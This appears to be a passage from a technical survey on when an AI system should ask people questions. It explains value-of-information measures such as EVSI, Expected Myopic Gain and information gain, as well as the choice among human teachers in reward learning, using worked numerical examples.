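Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added a model of how people answer, in which they mistakenly say yes or no at fixed rates, and a penalty for each question that partly reflects the mental effort of answering it. Boutilier also pointed out that a system relying on myopic estimates can stop asking too early.

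Averaging over utility functions also requires assuming a common scale, as Boutilier notes, because people's choices do not determine the scale of their utilities. If a user may be one of two types, the system has to decide how a gain of 0.1 for one type compares with a gain of 0.1 for the other. One convention gives each type's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0, but a different convention could change which question is best.

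### Which options to show

Standard gambles are unnatural questions. Online shops more often show a few products and record which one the customer picks. The products shown are both a recommendation and a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that a shop often does not have to compromise between making a good recommendation and asking an informative question.

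One of their examples has four laptops and two equally likely types of buyer. Video editors care only about speed, and travelling executives care only about battery life.

| Laptop | Utility to an editor | Utility to a traveller | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

If the shop can show only one laptop, it should show B or C. If it can show two and the buyer takes one of them, A and D together are worth 1.0, because each type of buyer finds an ideal laptop. B and C together are worth only 0.6, even though each has the highest expected utility on its own.

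Now suppose the shop uses the pair only as a question, and can recommend any of the four laptops afterwards. Editors and travellers choose differently from every pair, so the buyer's choice from any pair reveals their type and lets the shop recommend their ideal laptop. Each question is worth 1.0 - 0.55 = 0.45. The best pair to recommend, A and D, is therefore also one of the best questions to ask.

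The general proof replaces each option in a question with whatever the system would recommend if the person chose that option. Starting from B and C, this gives A and D. The new set is worth at least as much when recommended as the old set was when asked as a question, because the person picks a favourite directly and the system no longer has to guess it. A set is also never worth less as a question than as a recommendation, because the system can always recommend whatever the person picked. So no question of the same size can beat asking about the best set to recommend. The shop also doesn't need to ask about imaginary products, since real ones make equally good questions.

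The result is exact if people always pick their favourite option. It also holds if they pick each of the other options with a fixed small probability, provided the system can show fewer options, because every extra option is another one they could pick by mistake.

In the folder example, the options are "delete" and "leave alone", and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If the prior probability that the user wants the deletion is 0.85, letting the reviewer decide is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 10 - 0.15 × 0.1 × 40 = 7.05. The assistant expects the same value if it treats the answer as evidence and decides for itself. At a prior of 0.99, letting the reviewer decide is worth 8.87, but deleting the folder without asking is worth 9.5. The best set of at most two options then contains only "delete", so there is nothing to ask.

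A more realistic model is the Boltzmann-rational answerer, who picks the better option more often as the gap in value grows. The probability of picking $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable person. The best set to recommend is now only close to the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate how much the mistakes can cost. If the options differ in value by $z$, the average loss is $z/(1+e^{\beta z})$. Mistakes are common but cheap when $z$ is small, and expensive but rare when it is large. The loss is greatest when $z$ is about $1.28/\beta$, where the person is wrong 22% of the time and loses $0.279/\beta$ on average. For pairs, using the best recommendation as the question therefore costs at most $0.279/\beta$ of posterior expected utility.

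That guarantee is useful only when people are fairly reliable. In another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with five options and utilities between 0 and 1, the best question is worth 0.124 if there are no mistakes, 0.112 if $\beta$ is 10 and 0.020 if $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 1, asking about the best pair to recommend is worth 0.005, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.279, which is more than any question in the example is worth.

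Finding the best set exactly is slow. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that an exact search for the best question took two weeks with 506 options, while a greedy search for a good set to recommend took less than a second. The greedy method starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option increases the value of the set most. Each addition helps less when the set is already large, a property called submodularity. If people make no mistakes, a greedy set of $k$ options therefore has at least

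$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible value, both as a recommendation and as a question. This is 75% for pairs, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as the sets get larger. With the laptops, the greedy method might pick B and then D. This pair is worth 0.8 as a recommendation, but as a question it is as good as any other.

The guaranteed percentage applies to the total posterior expected utility, not to the improvement from asking. In the five-option example, the best pair gives 0.674, so the guarantee is 75% of that, or 0.506. The system could get 0.55 without asking anything, so the guarantee alone does not rule out a useless question.

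Researchers have since used the same criterion with other kinds of options and questions. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, use it to help people whom an automated system has refused something, such as a loan. Their method shows the person a few plans for reversing the refusal and asks which would be easiest to carry out. In their tests, a handful of questions led to plans that took up to 50% less effort than plans from methods that ignore individual preferences.

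Whole products can have too many attributes to compare comfortably, especially over a voice interface. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, therefore choose comparisons that mention only a few attributes. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, add questions such as whether the user would like a funnier film than those on the screen. Their answer model assumes that the user compares an ideal film with those films. It also accounts for uncertainty about what "funny" means, since the system has to learn the meaning from users' labels for films.

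### When an agent should interrupt its operator

Unlike a shop making a single recommendation, a robot takes many actions in a row, and an answer it gets now may matter several steps later. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, extends the calculation to an agent that works for a human operator and can ask for help.

The agent models its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for reaching each one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent is unsure which MDP is the right one, so it holds probabilities $\mu$ over several and follows the policy $\pi$ that has the highest expected long-term reward. After an answer $o$ to a question $q$, its probabilities become $\mu'$ and its best policy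 becomes $\pi'$. Cohn and colleagues define the gain as

$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu'}\left[V_M^{\pi'}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu'}\left[V_M^{\pi}\right]$$

where $V_M^{\pi}$ is the long-term reward from following policy $\pi$ in the MDP $M$, starting from the current state. Both terms use the new probabilities. It may seem more natural to subtract what the agent expected before it asked, but then bad news would look like a loss even when it saved the agent from a mistake.

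In the folder example, the assistant expects a value of 2.5 before asking. After a "no", it leaves the folder alone and gets 0, so subtracting the old expectation gives -2.5. But given the "no", its old plan of deleting the folder is worth -20.68, so the gain by Cohn and colleagues' definition is 20.68. After a "yes", the plan stays the same, so the gain is 0. The average gain is 0.22 × 20.68 = 4.55, which equals the EVSI calculated earlier.

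Subtracting the old expectation would also give 4.55 on average if the agent updates by Bayes' rule, so the agent would choose the same questions under either definition. The definitions differ in the value they assign to each answer, and only under Cohn and colleagues' version is that value never negative.

Expected Myopic Gain (EMG) is the average gain over all possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest EMG minus cost, if that is above zero, and otherwise carries on alone. Cohn and colleagues prove that this is the best possible choice under two conditions:

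1. The agent can ask exactly one question while it is in its current state.
2. After the answer, it commits to a policy and never changes it.

The method was tested in two small simulated worlds. The first is a grid of nine squares that the agent crosses to reach a goal. Each move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. In the experiments on reward queries, the agent knows these odds but doesn't know each square's reward, which can be -10, -2, 0 or 1. It can ask the operator about one square. The second world is a tree in which the agent makes two moves and finishes in one of four places with unknown rewards.

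This table shows the average increase in long-term reward from asking one question:

| How the question is chosen | Grid | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.851 | 0.0530 |
| Expected Myopic Gain | 1.23 | 0.0576 |
| Best fixed question | 1.34 | 0.0586 |
| All-knowing selector | 4.04 | 0.127 |

In the grid, questions selected with EMG gained 45% more than random questions. EMG selected one of two squares next to the start to ask about, because the agent has to pass through at least one of them and can choose which. In the tree, EMG's questions gained only 9% more, so a designer might reasonably skip the calculation there.

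An agent could not use the method in either of the last two rows. The best fixed question is the one with the highest average across all the simulated worlds, calculated after the fact. Part of its lead over EMG is luck, because symmetrical squares are equally good to ask about in advance but do not score equally in a finite sample. The all-knowing selector picks the most useful question for each world after seeing how every question would turn out. The gap between 1.23 and 4.04 is therefore a poor guide to how much a better method could gain.

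The operator in these experiments was always right, and the agent treated every answer as correct. The agent's prior was also correct, because Cohn and colleagues drew the simulated worlds from it. The experiments show that the calculation finds good questions when its assumptions hold, but they don't show that a real operator's answers would be worth as much. The question would also be a strange one to ask a person, who would have to give the probability of each possible reward on a particular square.

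Cohn and colleagues then relaxed the two conditions. When the agent could ask two questions about rewards in the grid, choosing each by EMG gained 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair, though EMG had the advantage of choosing the second question after hearing the first answer. When the agent could change its policy later, EMG could overvalue an answer because the agent would learn more anyway. In the tree, EMG valued a question about the results of an action at about 0.021. The question added only about 0.016 if the agent would also receive one random piece of information afterwards, and about 0.012 if it would receive two.

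The agent can also wait and ask only when an answer could change its next action. Waiting increased the gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about where moves lead in the grid, because the agent could ask about a danger once it was nearby. It made no difference for questions about rewards, because an agent that knows what its operator wants can use that knowledge from the first step.

### Preference questions in 2025 and 2026

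*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values a question by the expected reward of acting after the answer, as Chajewska and colleagues did. It also counts the value of the correction an action may prompt from the user, so an agent can learn what someone wants by acting and seeing whether they object.

In the folder example, suppose the user can restore deleted files, so the loss from an unwanted deletion is only 5 if the user notices it. If the user always notices, deleting the folder without asking is worth 8.5 - 0.15 × 5 = 7.75. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 8.5 minus the burden of the question, so the assistant should ask only if that burden is less than 0.75. If the user notices only half of the unwanted deletions, and the loss from each of the others is still 40, deleting without asking is worth about 5.1, and the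 assistant should ask if the burden is less than about 3.4. An agent that overestimates how often people notice its mistakes will therefore ask too little.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) also aims at a decision rather than a full picture of people's preferences, but it doesn't use a prior. It looks for a lottery over several alternatives that every member of a group would accept, by asking members whether they accept particular lotteries. The paper bounds the number of questions needed in the worst case, but this bound can't show whether one more question is worth a person's time.

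Other recent methods score preference questions by expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it affects a decision. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several comparisons ahead to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. *QUIVER* (2026) helps choose among designs that trade off several objectives. At each step it either asks about preferences or evaluates another design, whichever offers more improvement per unit of cost. It measures the improvement from a preference question as a reduction in uncertainty and from an evaluation as a gain in expected utility. These have different units, so the balance between asking and evaluating depends partly on how the designer scales them.

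*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. The robot asks about the parts of the reward that its earlier information left unclear, and chooses among these questions by information gain. Vendrov and colleagues object to this measure because often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation. The objection is weaker for a robot that will use the learned reward in many later tasks, because its designers may not yet know which decisions an answer will affect.

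## Whose answer is worth paying for?

A system that can reach several people has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask. This is simple when only one decision is at stake and the system knows how accurate each person is. It calculates the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for each person, subtracts the price, and asks the person with the highest result. The table shows this calculation for the folder example, with a prior of 0.85 and three invented reviewers. The last column shows the results when every gain and loss is ten times larger.

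| Reviewer | Accuracy | Price | EVSI | EVSI minus price | EVSI minus price at ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 99% | 2.0 | 5.86 | 3.86 | 56.6 |
| Colleague | 90% | 0.5 | 4.55 | 4.05 | 45.0 |
| Casual reviewer | 70% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 16.4 |

The colleague is the best choice for this folder, and the specialist is worth the extra money only when the stakes are higher. A majority vote of nine casual reviewers would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but it would cost 0.9, and the colleague is just as accurate for 0.5.

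Language models often get this kind of calculation wrong, even when given the numbers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models simulated jobs with unreliable partners, and told them how the partners performed and what each action cost. In 74 of the 324 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before deciding whether to replace one of them. Testing was not worth its price in 32 of these 74, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests between them, and 61 of those would have been useless even if free. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at every stage in 97% of all 324 scenarios.

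### When a less reliable judge is more informative

In the folder example, a more accurate reviewer is worth at least as much as a less accurate one before subtracting the price. The assistant could imitate a careless reviewer by randomly flipping some of a careful reviewer's answers, so the careful answers must be at least as useful. This argument doesn't hold when people compare two options and the system needs to estimate how much better one is than the other.

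The Boltzmann-rational answerer from the previous section picks the better of two options with a probability $p$ that rises with $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between them. An answerer with a $\beta$ of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always chooses the better option.

Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 4, and a system assigns each gap a probability of 50%. A perfect judge picks A in both cases, so even a thousand answers would leave those probabilities unchanged. A judge with a $\beta$ of 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 4. If this judge picks B once, the probability that the gap is 1 rises to 94%. If the judge instead picks A ten times in a row, the probability that the gap is 4 rises to 95%. The system can't get the same information by flipping a perfect judge's answers,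 because it would have to flip them more often when the gap is small, and the size of the gap is unknown.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most rational teacher (a person whose answers a system learns from) is not always the most informative. In their model, the information that one answer carries about the gap is proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. A more reliable judge's choices respond more sharply to the gap, which raises $\beta^2$, but the judge also makes fewer mistakes to learn from, which lowers $p(1-p)$. For a given gap, the product is largest when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, where the judge picks the better option 92% of the time.

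The best judge therefore depends on the gap. This table uses the formula to estimate how many answers it would take to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5:

| Judge's $\beta$ | Answers needed if the gap is 1 | Answers needed if the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 | 146 |
| 1 | 20 | 226 |
| 2.4 | 9 | about 10,000 |
| 5 | 24 | about 78 million |

The same effect appears when a system learns from what people do. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver on a motorway. A far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they like to go fast, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer has the right model of the person.

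### Choosing a teacher for each question

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this into a method for deciding whom to ask. Their system is learning a reward function, which scores each item by multiplying its features by a list of weights $w$ and adding up the results. It knows every teacher's $\beta$ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick two items at random.
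2. For each teacher, calculate how far off the system's beliefs about $w$ would be, on average, after that teacher compared the two items.
3. Ask the teacher with the lowest expected error, and update the beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The method is greedy, since it considers only the effect of the next answer. Barnett and colleagues measure error in two ways. If $Q$ is the system's probability distribution over the weights and $w^*$ is the true list, then

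$$\text{Mean squared error} = \int Q(w)\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\,dw, \qquad \text{Log loss} = -\log Q(w^*)$$

Mean squared error is large when the system assigns substantial probability to weights far from the true weights $w^*$. Log loss depends only on the probability it assigns to $w^*$ itself. Since $w^*$ is unknown, the system averages each measure over its current probability distribution over the weights.

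Barnett and colleagues prove that, with enough random comparisons, the system's beliefs converge on the true weights. On average, each answer raises the odds of the true weights against any rival, and these gains add up without limit. Every teacher's $\beta$ must be positive and finite, because answers at $\beta = 0$ are random and carry no information, while answers at infinite $\beta$ reveal only which item is better. The prior must also give the true weights nonzero probability.

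Which teacher is most informative depends on the system's current estimate of the gap between the two items. If either item could plausibly be better, or the estimate is very uncertain, the system should ask a teacher with a high $\beta$. Once one item is fairly certain to be better and the range of estimates is narrow, a teacher with a $\beta$ of around 1 can be more useful.

Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurants with three features: cleanliness, spiciness, and whether the restaurant caters for vegans. The 21 teachers had values of $\beta$ spread evenly from 0 to 4. The system asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs, with different true weights across runs. Choosing the teacher by either error measure led to more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, asking one at random, or always asking the teacher with a $\beta$ of 1. The system mostly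 asked highly rational teachers at first and moved to less rational ones as it became more confident.

This result is about accurate beliefs, which do not always lead to better decisions. Choosing the teacher with the lowest expected squared error is the same as choosing the one with the highest EVSI when the system's only job is to report the weights. A system that recommends restaurants only has to rank them, and doubling all three weights doubles every restaurant's score without changing the ranking. It therefore needs only the ratios between the weights, which a perfect judge could teach it by comparing enough different pairs. Some of the extra accuracy from less rational teachers may therefore not improve the recommendations. The experiment also has no prices, so it can't show when a teacher is too expensive or when to stop asking.

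Liu and colleagues tested their method on a decision, using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a scale that goes up to 100. They used the method to choose 5,000 comparisons, picking both the question and the group of people to answer it, and trained a reward model on the results. The reward model then picked the best of two to four candidate answers to each question. Its picks had an average human rating of 69.7, one point higher than the 68.7 achieved when both the questions and the groups were random. With larger batches of comparisons, the gain was half a point (69.8 compared with 69.3).

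### Paying for answers while acting

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; revised journal version, 2026) adds prices and decisions to the problem. Its model, the hidden utility bandit, extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, pulling an arm produces an item, and the system sees the item but not how much it is worth. At each step, the system either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare two random items. It tries to maximize total utility, with later steps counting for less.

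In the main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the program doesn't know these values. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student prefers application papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so the program needs to know by how much.

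Suppose the program is uncertain only about whether application papers are worth 6 or 8, with equal probability, and it will make one recommendation. Perfect information is then worth 0.1. If a professor compares an application paper with a benchmark paper, the answer is worth nothing from a perfect judge, about 0.003 from one with a $\beta$ of 1, and about 0.013 from one with a $\beta$ of 1.5. The less reliable professors' answers are worth more than the perfect judge's, but still not much. The perfect judge's answer is worthless only because the program asked the wrong question. If that professor compared the two conferences directly, the answer would be worth the full 0.1. This fits Viappiani and Boutilier's result that the best options to recommend also make the best question.

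To decide when to ask and whom, Freedman and colleagues treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting in sequence when the true state is hidden. The parts of the POMDP are:

- The hidden state, which never changes, consists of the value of every item and the mix of items that each arm produces.
- The actions are the arms and the teachers.
- The reward is the average value of an arm's items, or minus the teacher's fee.
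- The observation is the item from the arm, or the two items the teacher compared and which one the teacher preferred.

In this model, a question has value only if it leads to better arm pulls later. The Active Teacher Selection method estimates that value by tree search. It keeps a large set of weighted guesses about the hidden state and simulates many sequences of actions and answers. When a simulation reaches its maximum depth, the method estimates the remaining value by assuming the system keeps pulling the arm that looks best at that point. After the simulations, it takes the action with the highest average result, updates the guesses and searches again. With enough simulations, the search converges on the best possible action.

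The experiment ran 20 versions of the conference problem 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The professors charged nothing, so the only drawback of asking was that the student got no recommendation that day. Active Teacher Selection earned more than methods that explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stuck with whichever conference looked best. It also learned the values of the papers more accurately. The methods that explored for 100 or 200 steps recommended the best conference about as often, but lost too much reward while exploring. When Freedman and colleagues added fees, the system asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

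Choosing which professor to ask mattered a great deal. When the system could decide only whether to ask, and the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

However, this experiment is weak evidence about whether less reliable teachers are useful. The three professors had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first was guessing and the second nearly was. By the formula above, even 1,000 answers from the second would measure the gap between two kinds of paper with a standard error of about 6, while the gaps in the example are between 3 and 7. The system probably did well by avoiding both. The methods that explored first had to use the second professor's answers, so some of their disadvantage may come from the professor rather than the schedule.

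### The vaccine trial

Freedman and colleagues also modelled a trial of COVID-19 vaccines, in which the "teachers" are three ways of testing for infection. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are the patient's symptoms. Having no symptoms is worth 8, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5.

| Test | Price in US dollars | Price in utility | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 1.20 | 0.006 | 0.36 |
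| Antigen test | 42 | 0.21 | 1.32 |
| PCR test | 62 | 0.31 | 2.54 |

Vaccine A is best, with an average utility of 7.5, compared with 5.75 for vaccine B and 5.0 for no vaccine. Active Teacher Selection identified it with few tests. The methods that explored first also identified it, but ran far more tests. An algorithm that chose among the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

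Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random algorithm did better because it avoided the loss of reward from testing. Most of that loss comes from using up a step in which the system could have treated a patient, rather than from the price of the test. A random choice of arm earns about 6.1 on average, roughly 20 times the price of a PCR test. Finding vaccine A raises the average from 6.1 to 7.5, so it takes several later patients to make up for each test.

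Unless the random algorithm won by luck, its win also shows that the tree search didn't find the best plan here. The best plan can't earn less than never testing, because never testing is one of the available plans. The vaccine problem had five times as many possible states as the conference problem, which made the search harder.

If the trial is meant to identify the best vaccine, the reward leaves out most of the benefit, which would go to people vaccinated after the trial. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) would count those people, and with a large enough population the random algorithm would score far worse.

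### Do the answerers want the same thing?

All of these methods assume that the teachers share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they report it. Suppose instead that 73% of people strongly prefer A, 27% strongly prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. Their answers will look like those of a single group with a $\beta$ of 1 whose utility for A is 1 higher than for B. A system that assumes shared values will wrongly infer that everyone slightly prefers A. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the problem of conflicting values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

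People who share values can also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer very consistently, so a consistency check would not reveal the difference.

### Can a system find out who is reliable?

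A system that sees only people's choices can't fully separate reliability from the size of the gap, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by $\Delta$. A judge with a $\beta$ of 1 facing a gap of 4 is as likely to give each answer as a judge with a $\beta$ of 4 facing a gap of 1.

Freedman and colleagues partly solve this problem by having every teacher compare the same two items many times. If one teacher picks the better item 73% of the time and another 98%, the second has about four times the $\beta$ of the first, regardless of the gap between the items. They tested this on two simulated teachers with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1, scaling the larger estimate to 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.061. The scaling puts nearly all of that error on the weaker teacher, whose estimate was therefore typically off by at least 0.25. The method can therefore tell a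 good teacher from a useless one, but it isn't accurate enough to choose between two similar ones.

Liu and colleagues estimate a separate $\beta$ for each of 14 groups of people on each of 22 topics. To fix the scale, they set every group's $\beta$ to 1 on the first topic. One fixed value would have been enough, so they also assume that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In simulations, their method still worked when they added random errors to the values of $\beta$. These errors only made teachers look more reliable than they were, and they affected only the choice of questions and teachers. In practice, a wrong $\beta$ would also distort what the system learns from the answers.

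Modelling each person's reliability as a single number may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises the models of Barnett, Freedman and their colleagues for assuming that each person is equally reliable in every context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each answer its own $\beta$, which is lower when the answer seems likely to reflect a cognitive bias.

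Ghafouri and colleagues' data support the critics. They studied how consistently about 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot. The topic accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in consistency as the person did, and people's age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of it. Their measure of consistency is imperfect because it is based on how much a person's ratings vary across requests on the same topic, and some of those requests are more harmful than others.

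Measuring reliability also takes some of the human attention that the system is meant to save. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20 items, to estimate that person's consistency. If reliability differs across 22 topics and each topic needs its own estimate, each person would have to repeat more than 300 items. Reliability may be impossible to measure in existing data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many public preference datasets do not record who gave which answer.

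A system that pays only for consistent answers could be biased toward stricter raters, even if it estimates consistency accurately. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

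## Why not simply ask about whatever is most uncertain?

Calculating EVSI requires a utility for every decision, and designers often don't have one. Many systems therefore ignore the decision and ask about whatever is most uncertain. This is the usual approach in active learning, the part of machine learning that studies which examples people should label.

### Four measures of uncertainty

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The usual measure of predictive uncertainty is entropy. If the possible answers $y$ to a question $q$ have probabilities $P(y\mid q)$, their entropy in bits is

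$$H(y\mid q) = -\sum_y P(y\mid q)\log_2 P(y\mid q)$$

A yes-or-no question has 1 bit of entropy if both answers are equally likely and 0.29 bits if one answer is 95% likely.

An answer can also be hard to predict because the person is undecided, in which case the system learns very little from it. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether "table" is a positive or negative word. People answer almost at random, so the answer stays uncertain however often the system asks.

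Measuring disagreement between models avoids this problem. The system trains several models on the same answers, then asks the questions on which their predictions differ most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes this as the most common rule based on uncertainty, with the variance of the predictions as the score. If every model predicts a 50% chance that someone will call "table" positive, the variance is zero and the system asks about something else.

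Volume removal, a rule from robotics, treats the possible reward functions as a space and tries to cut away as much of it as possible, whatever the person answers. Because people make mistakes, an answer lowers the weight of some reward functions without ruling them out. A question's score is the weight that its least helpful answer would remove:

$$\min_y \left[1 - P(y\mid q)\right]$$

For a yes-or-no question, the volume removal score is the probability of the less likely answer. Volume removal therefore ranks such questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does, and it has the same weakness of giving a comparison between two identical options the highest possible score, 0.5.

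Expected information gain corrects for this randomness explicitly. It subtracts the entropy that would remain, on average, if the system already knew the true state $\theta$:

$$\text{Information gain}(q) = H(y\mid q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y\mid q,\theta)\right]$$

This equals the expected fall in the entropy of the system's beliefs about $\theta$. To estimate it, the system can draw several reward models from its posterior, calculate the entropy of their average prediction, and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions. The table applies all four measures to a system with two equally likely models, each predicting the chance of a "yes".

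| Model A | Model B | Predictive uncertainty (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 21% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Predictions of 1% and 21% have the same variance as predictions of 40% and 60%, but three times the information gain. A "yes" is so unlikely under model A, which predicts 1%, that getting one would almost rule that model out.

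D-optimal design, which Liu and colleagues used to choose questions and teachers, is closely related. It picks the comparisons that most shrink the region where the true weights probably lie. If the system's beliefs follow a normal distribution, their entropy depends only on the volume of that region, so shrinking it is the same as gaining information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that these designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximations are.

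### An informative question can be worthless

Suppose an assistant is about to email a document to a client and can ask its user one question, which the user will answer correctly. It could ask whether the user prefers meetings in the morning or the afternoon. It assigns equal probability to each, but nobody is planning a meeting. Or it could ask whether the document is confidential, to which it assigns a 5% probability. Sending the document is worth +10 if it isn't confidential and -100 if it is.

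If the assistant doesn't ask, it sends the document, because sending has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it asks about confidentiality, it sends the document only when that is safe, and the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

| Question | Information gain | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Morning or afternoon meetings? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is the document confidential? | 0.29 bits | 5.0 |

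All four measures of uncertainty favour the question about meetings, however bad a leak would be, because none of their formulas includes the harm from a leak. If that harm were 1 instead of 100, asking about confidentiality would be worth only 0.05. If it were 1,000, asking would be worth 9.5, because the assistant would otherwise not send the document at all.

An answer's information gain does limit its value. If no decision's utility varies by more than $R$ across the possible states, Pinsker's inequality implies that an answer with an information gain of $I$ bits is worth at most $R\sqrt{I\ln 2/2}$. For the question about confidentiality, this limit is about 35, seven times the true value, so it is mainly useful for ruling out questions whose answers carry almost no information.

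A similar problem arises when a system is learning which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Suppose it estimates that one answer to a cooking question is better than the other by 3, give or take 2, and that one answer to a tax question is better by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The cooking estimate is less precise, but it already shows which answer is better, while the tax estimate doesn't. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) therefore score each pair by its margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. This gives -1 for the cooking pair and 0.3 for the tax pair, so the system asks about the tax pair.

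Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. Their example has $d$ unrelated pairs, with a gap of 1 in every pair except one, where the gap is a small number $\epsilon$. Always choosing the pair with the widest margin of error takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to identify the better answer in every pair, while their rule takes about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

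This rule is closer to EVSI than the others, but it treats every wrong choice as equally bad. In this example, about half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where choosing the worse answer loses only 0.1. If labels were expensive, a system using EVSI would probably leave that pair undecided.

### When information gain is the right measure

Information gain is a special case of EVSI, as José Bernardo showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). Suppose the decision is which probability distribution $r$ to report, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the truth, $\log_2 r(\theta)$. The best report is then whatever the reporter actually believes. If those beliefs are $p$, the expected utility is $-H(p)$. After an answer $y$ they become $p_y$, and the expected utility becomes $-H(p_y)$. Therefore

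$$\text{EVSI} = H(p) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(p_y)$$

and this is exactly the information gain. Barnett and colleagues' log loss for choosing teachers is the same score with the sign reversed. Under it, the question about meetings really is worth more than the question about confidentiality, because an error about either fact is penalised in the same way.

Information gain also has the practical advantage of needing only a prior and an answer model, not utilities, and researchers have developed robust versions for when either may be wrong. It is also positive for answers that help only in combination with others. In the folder example, a single answer from the reviewer who is right 55% of the time has an EVSI of zero but an information gain of about 0.004 bits.

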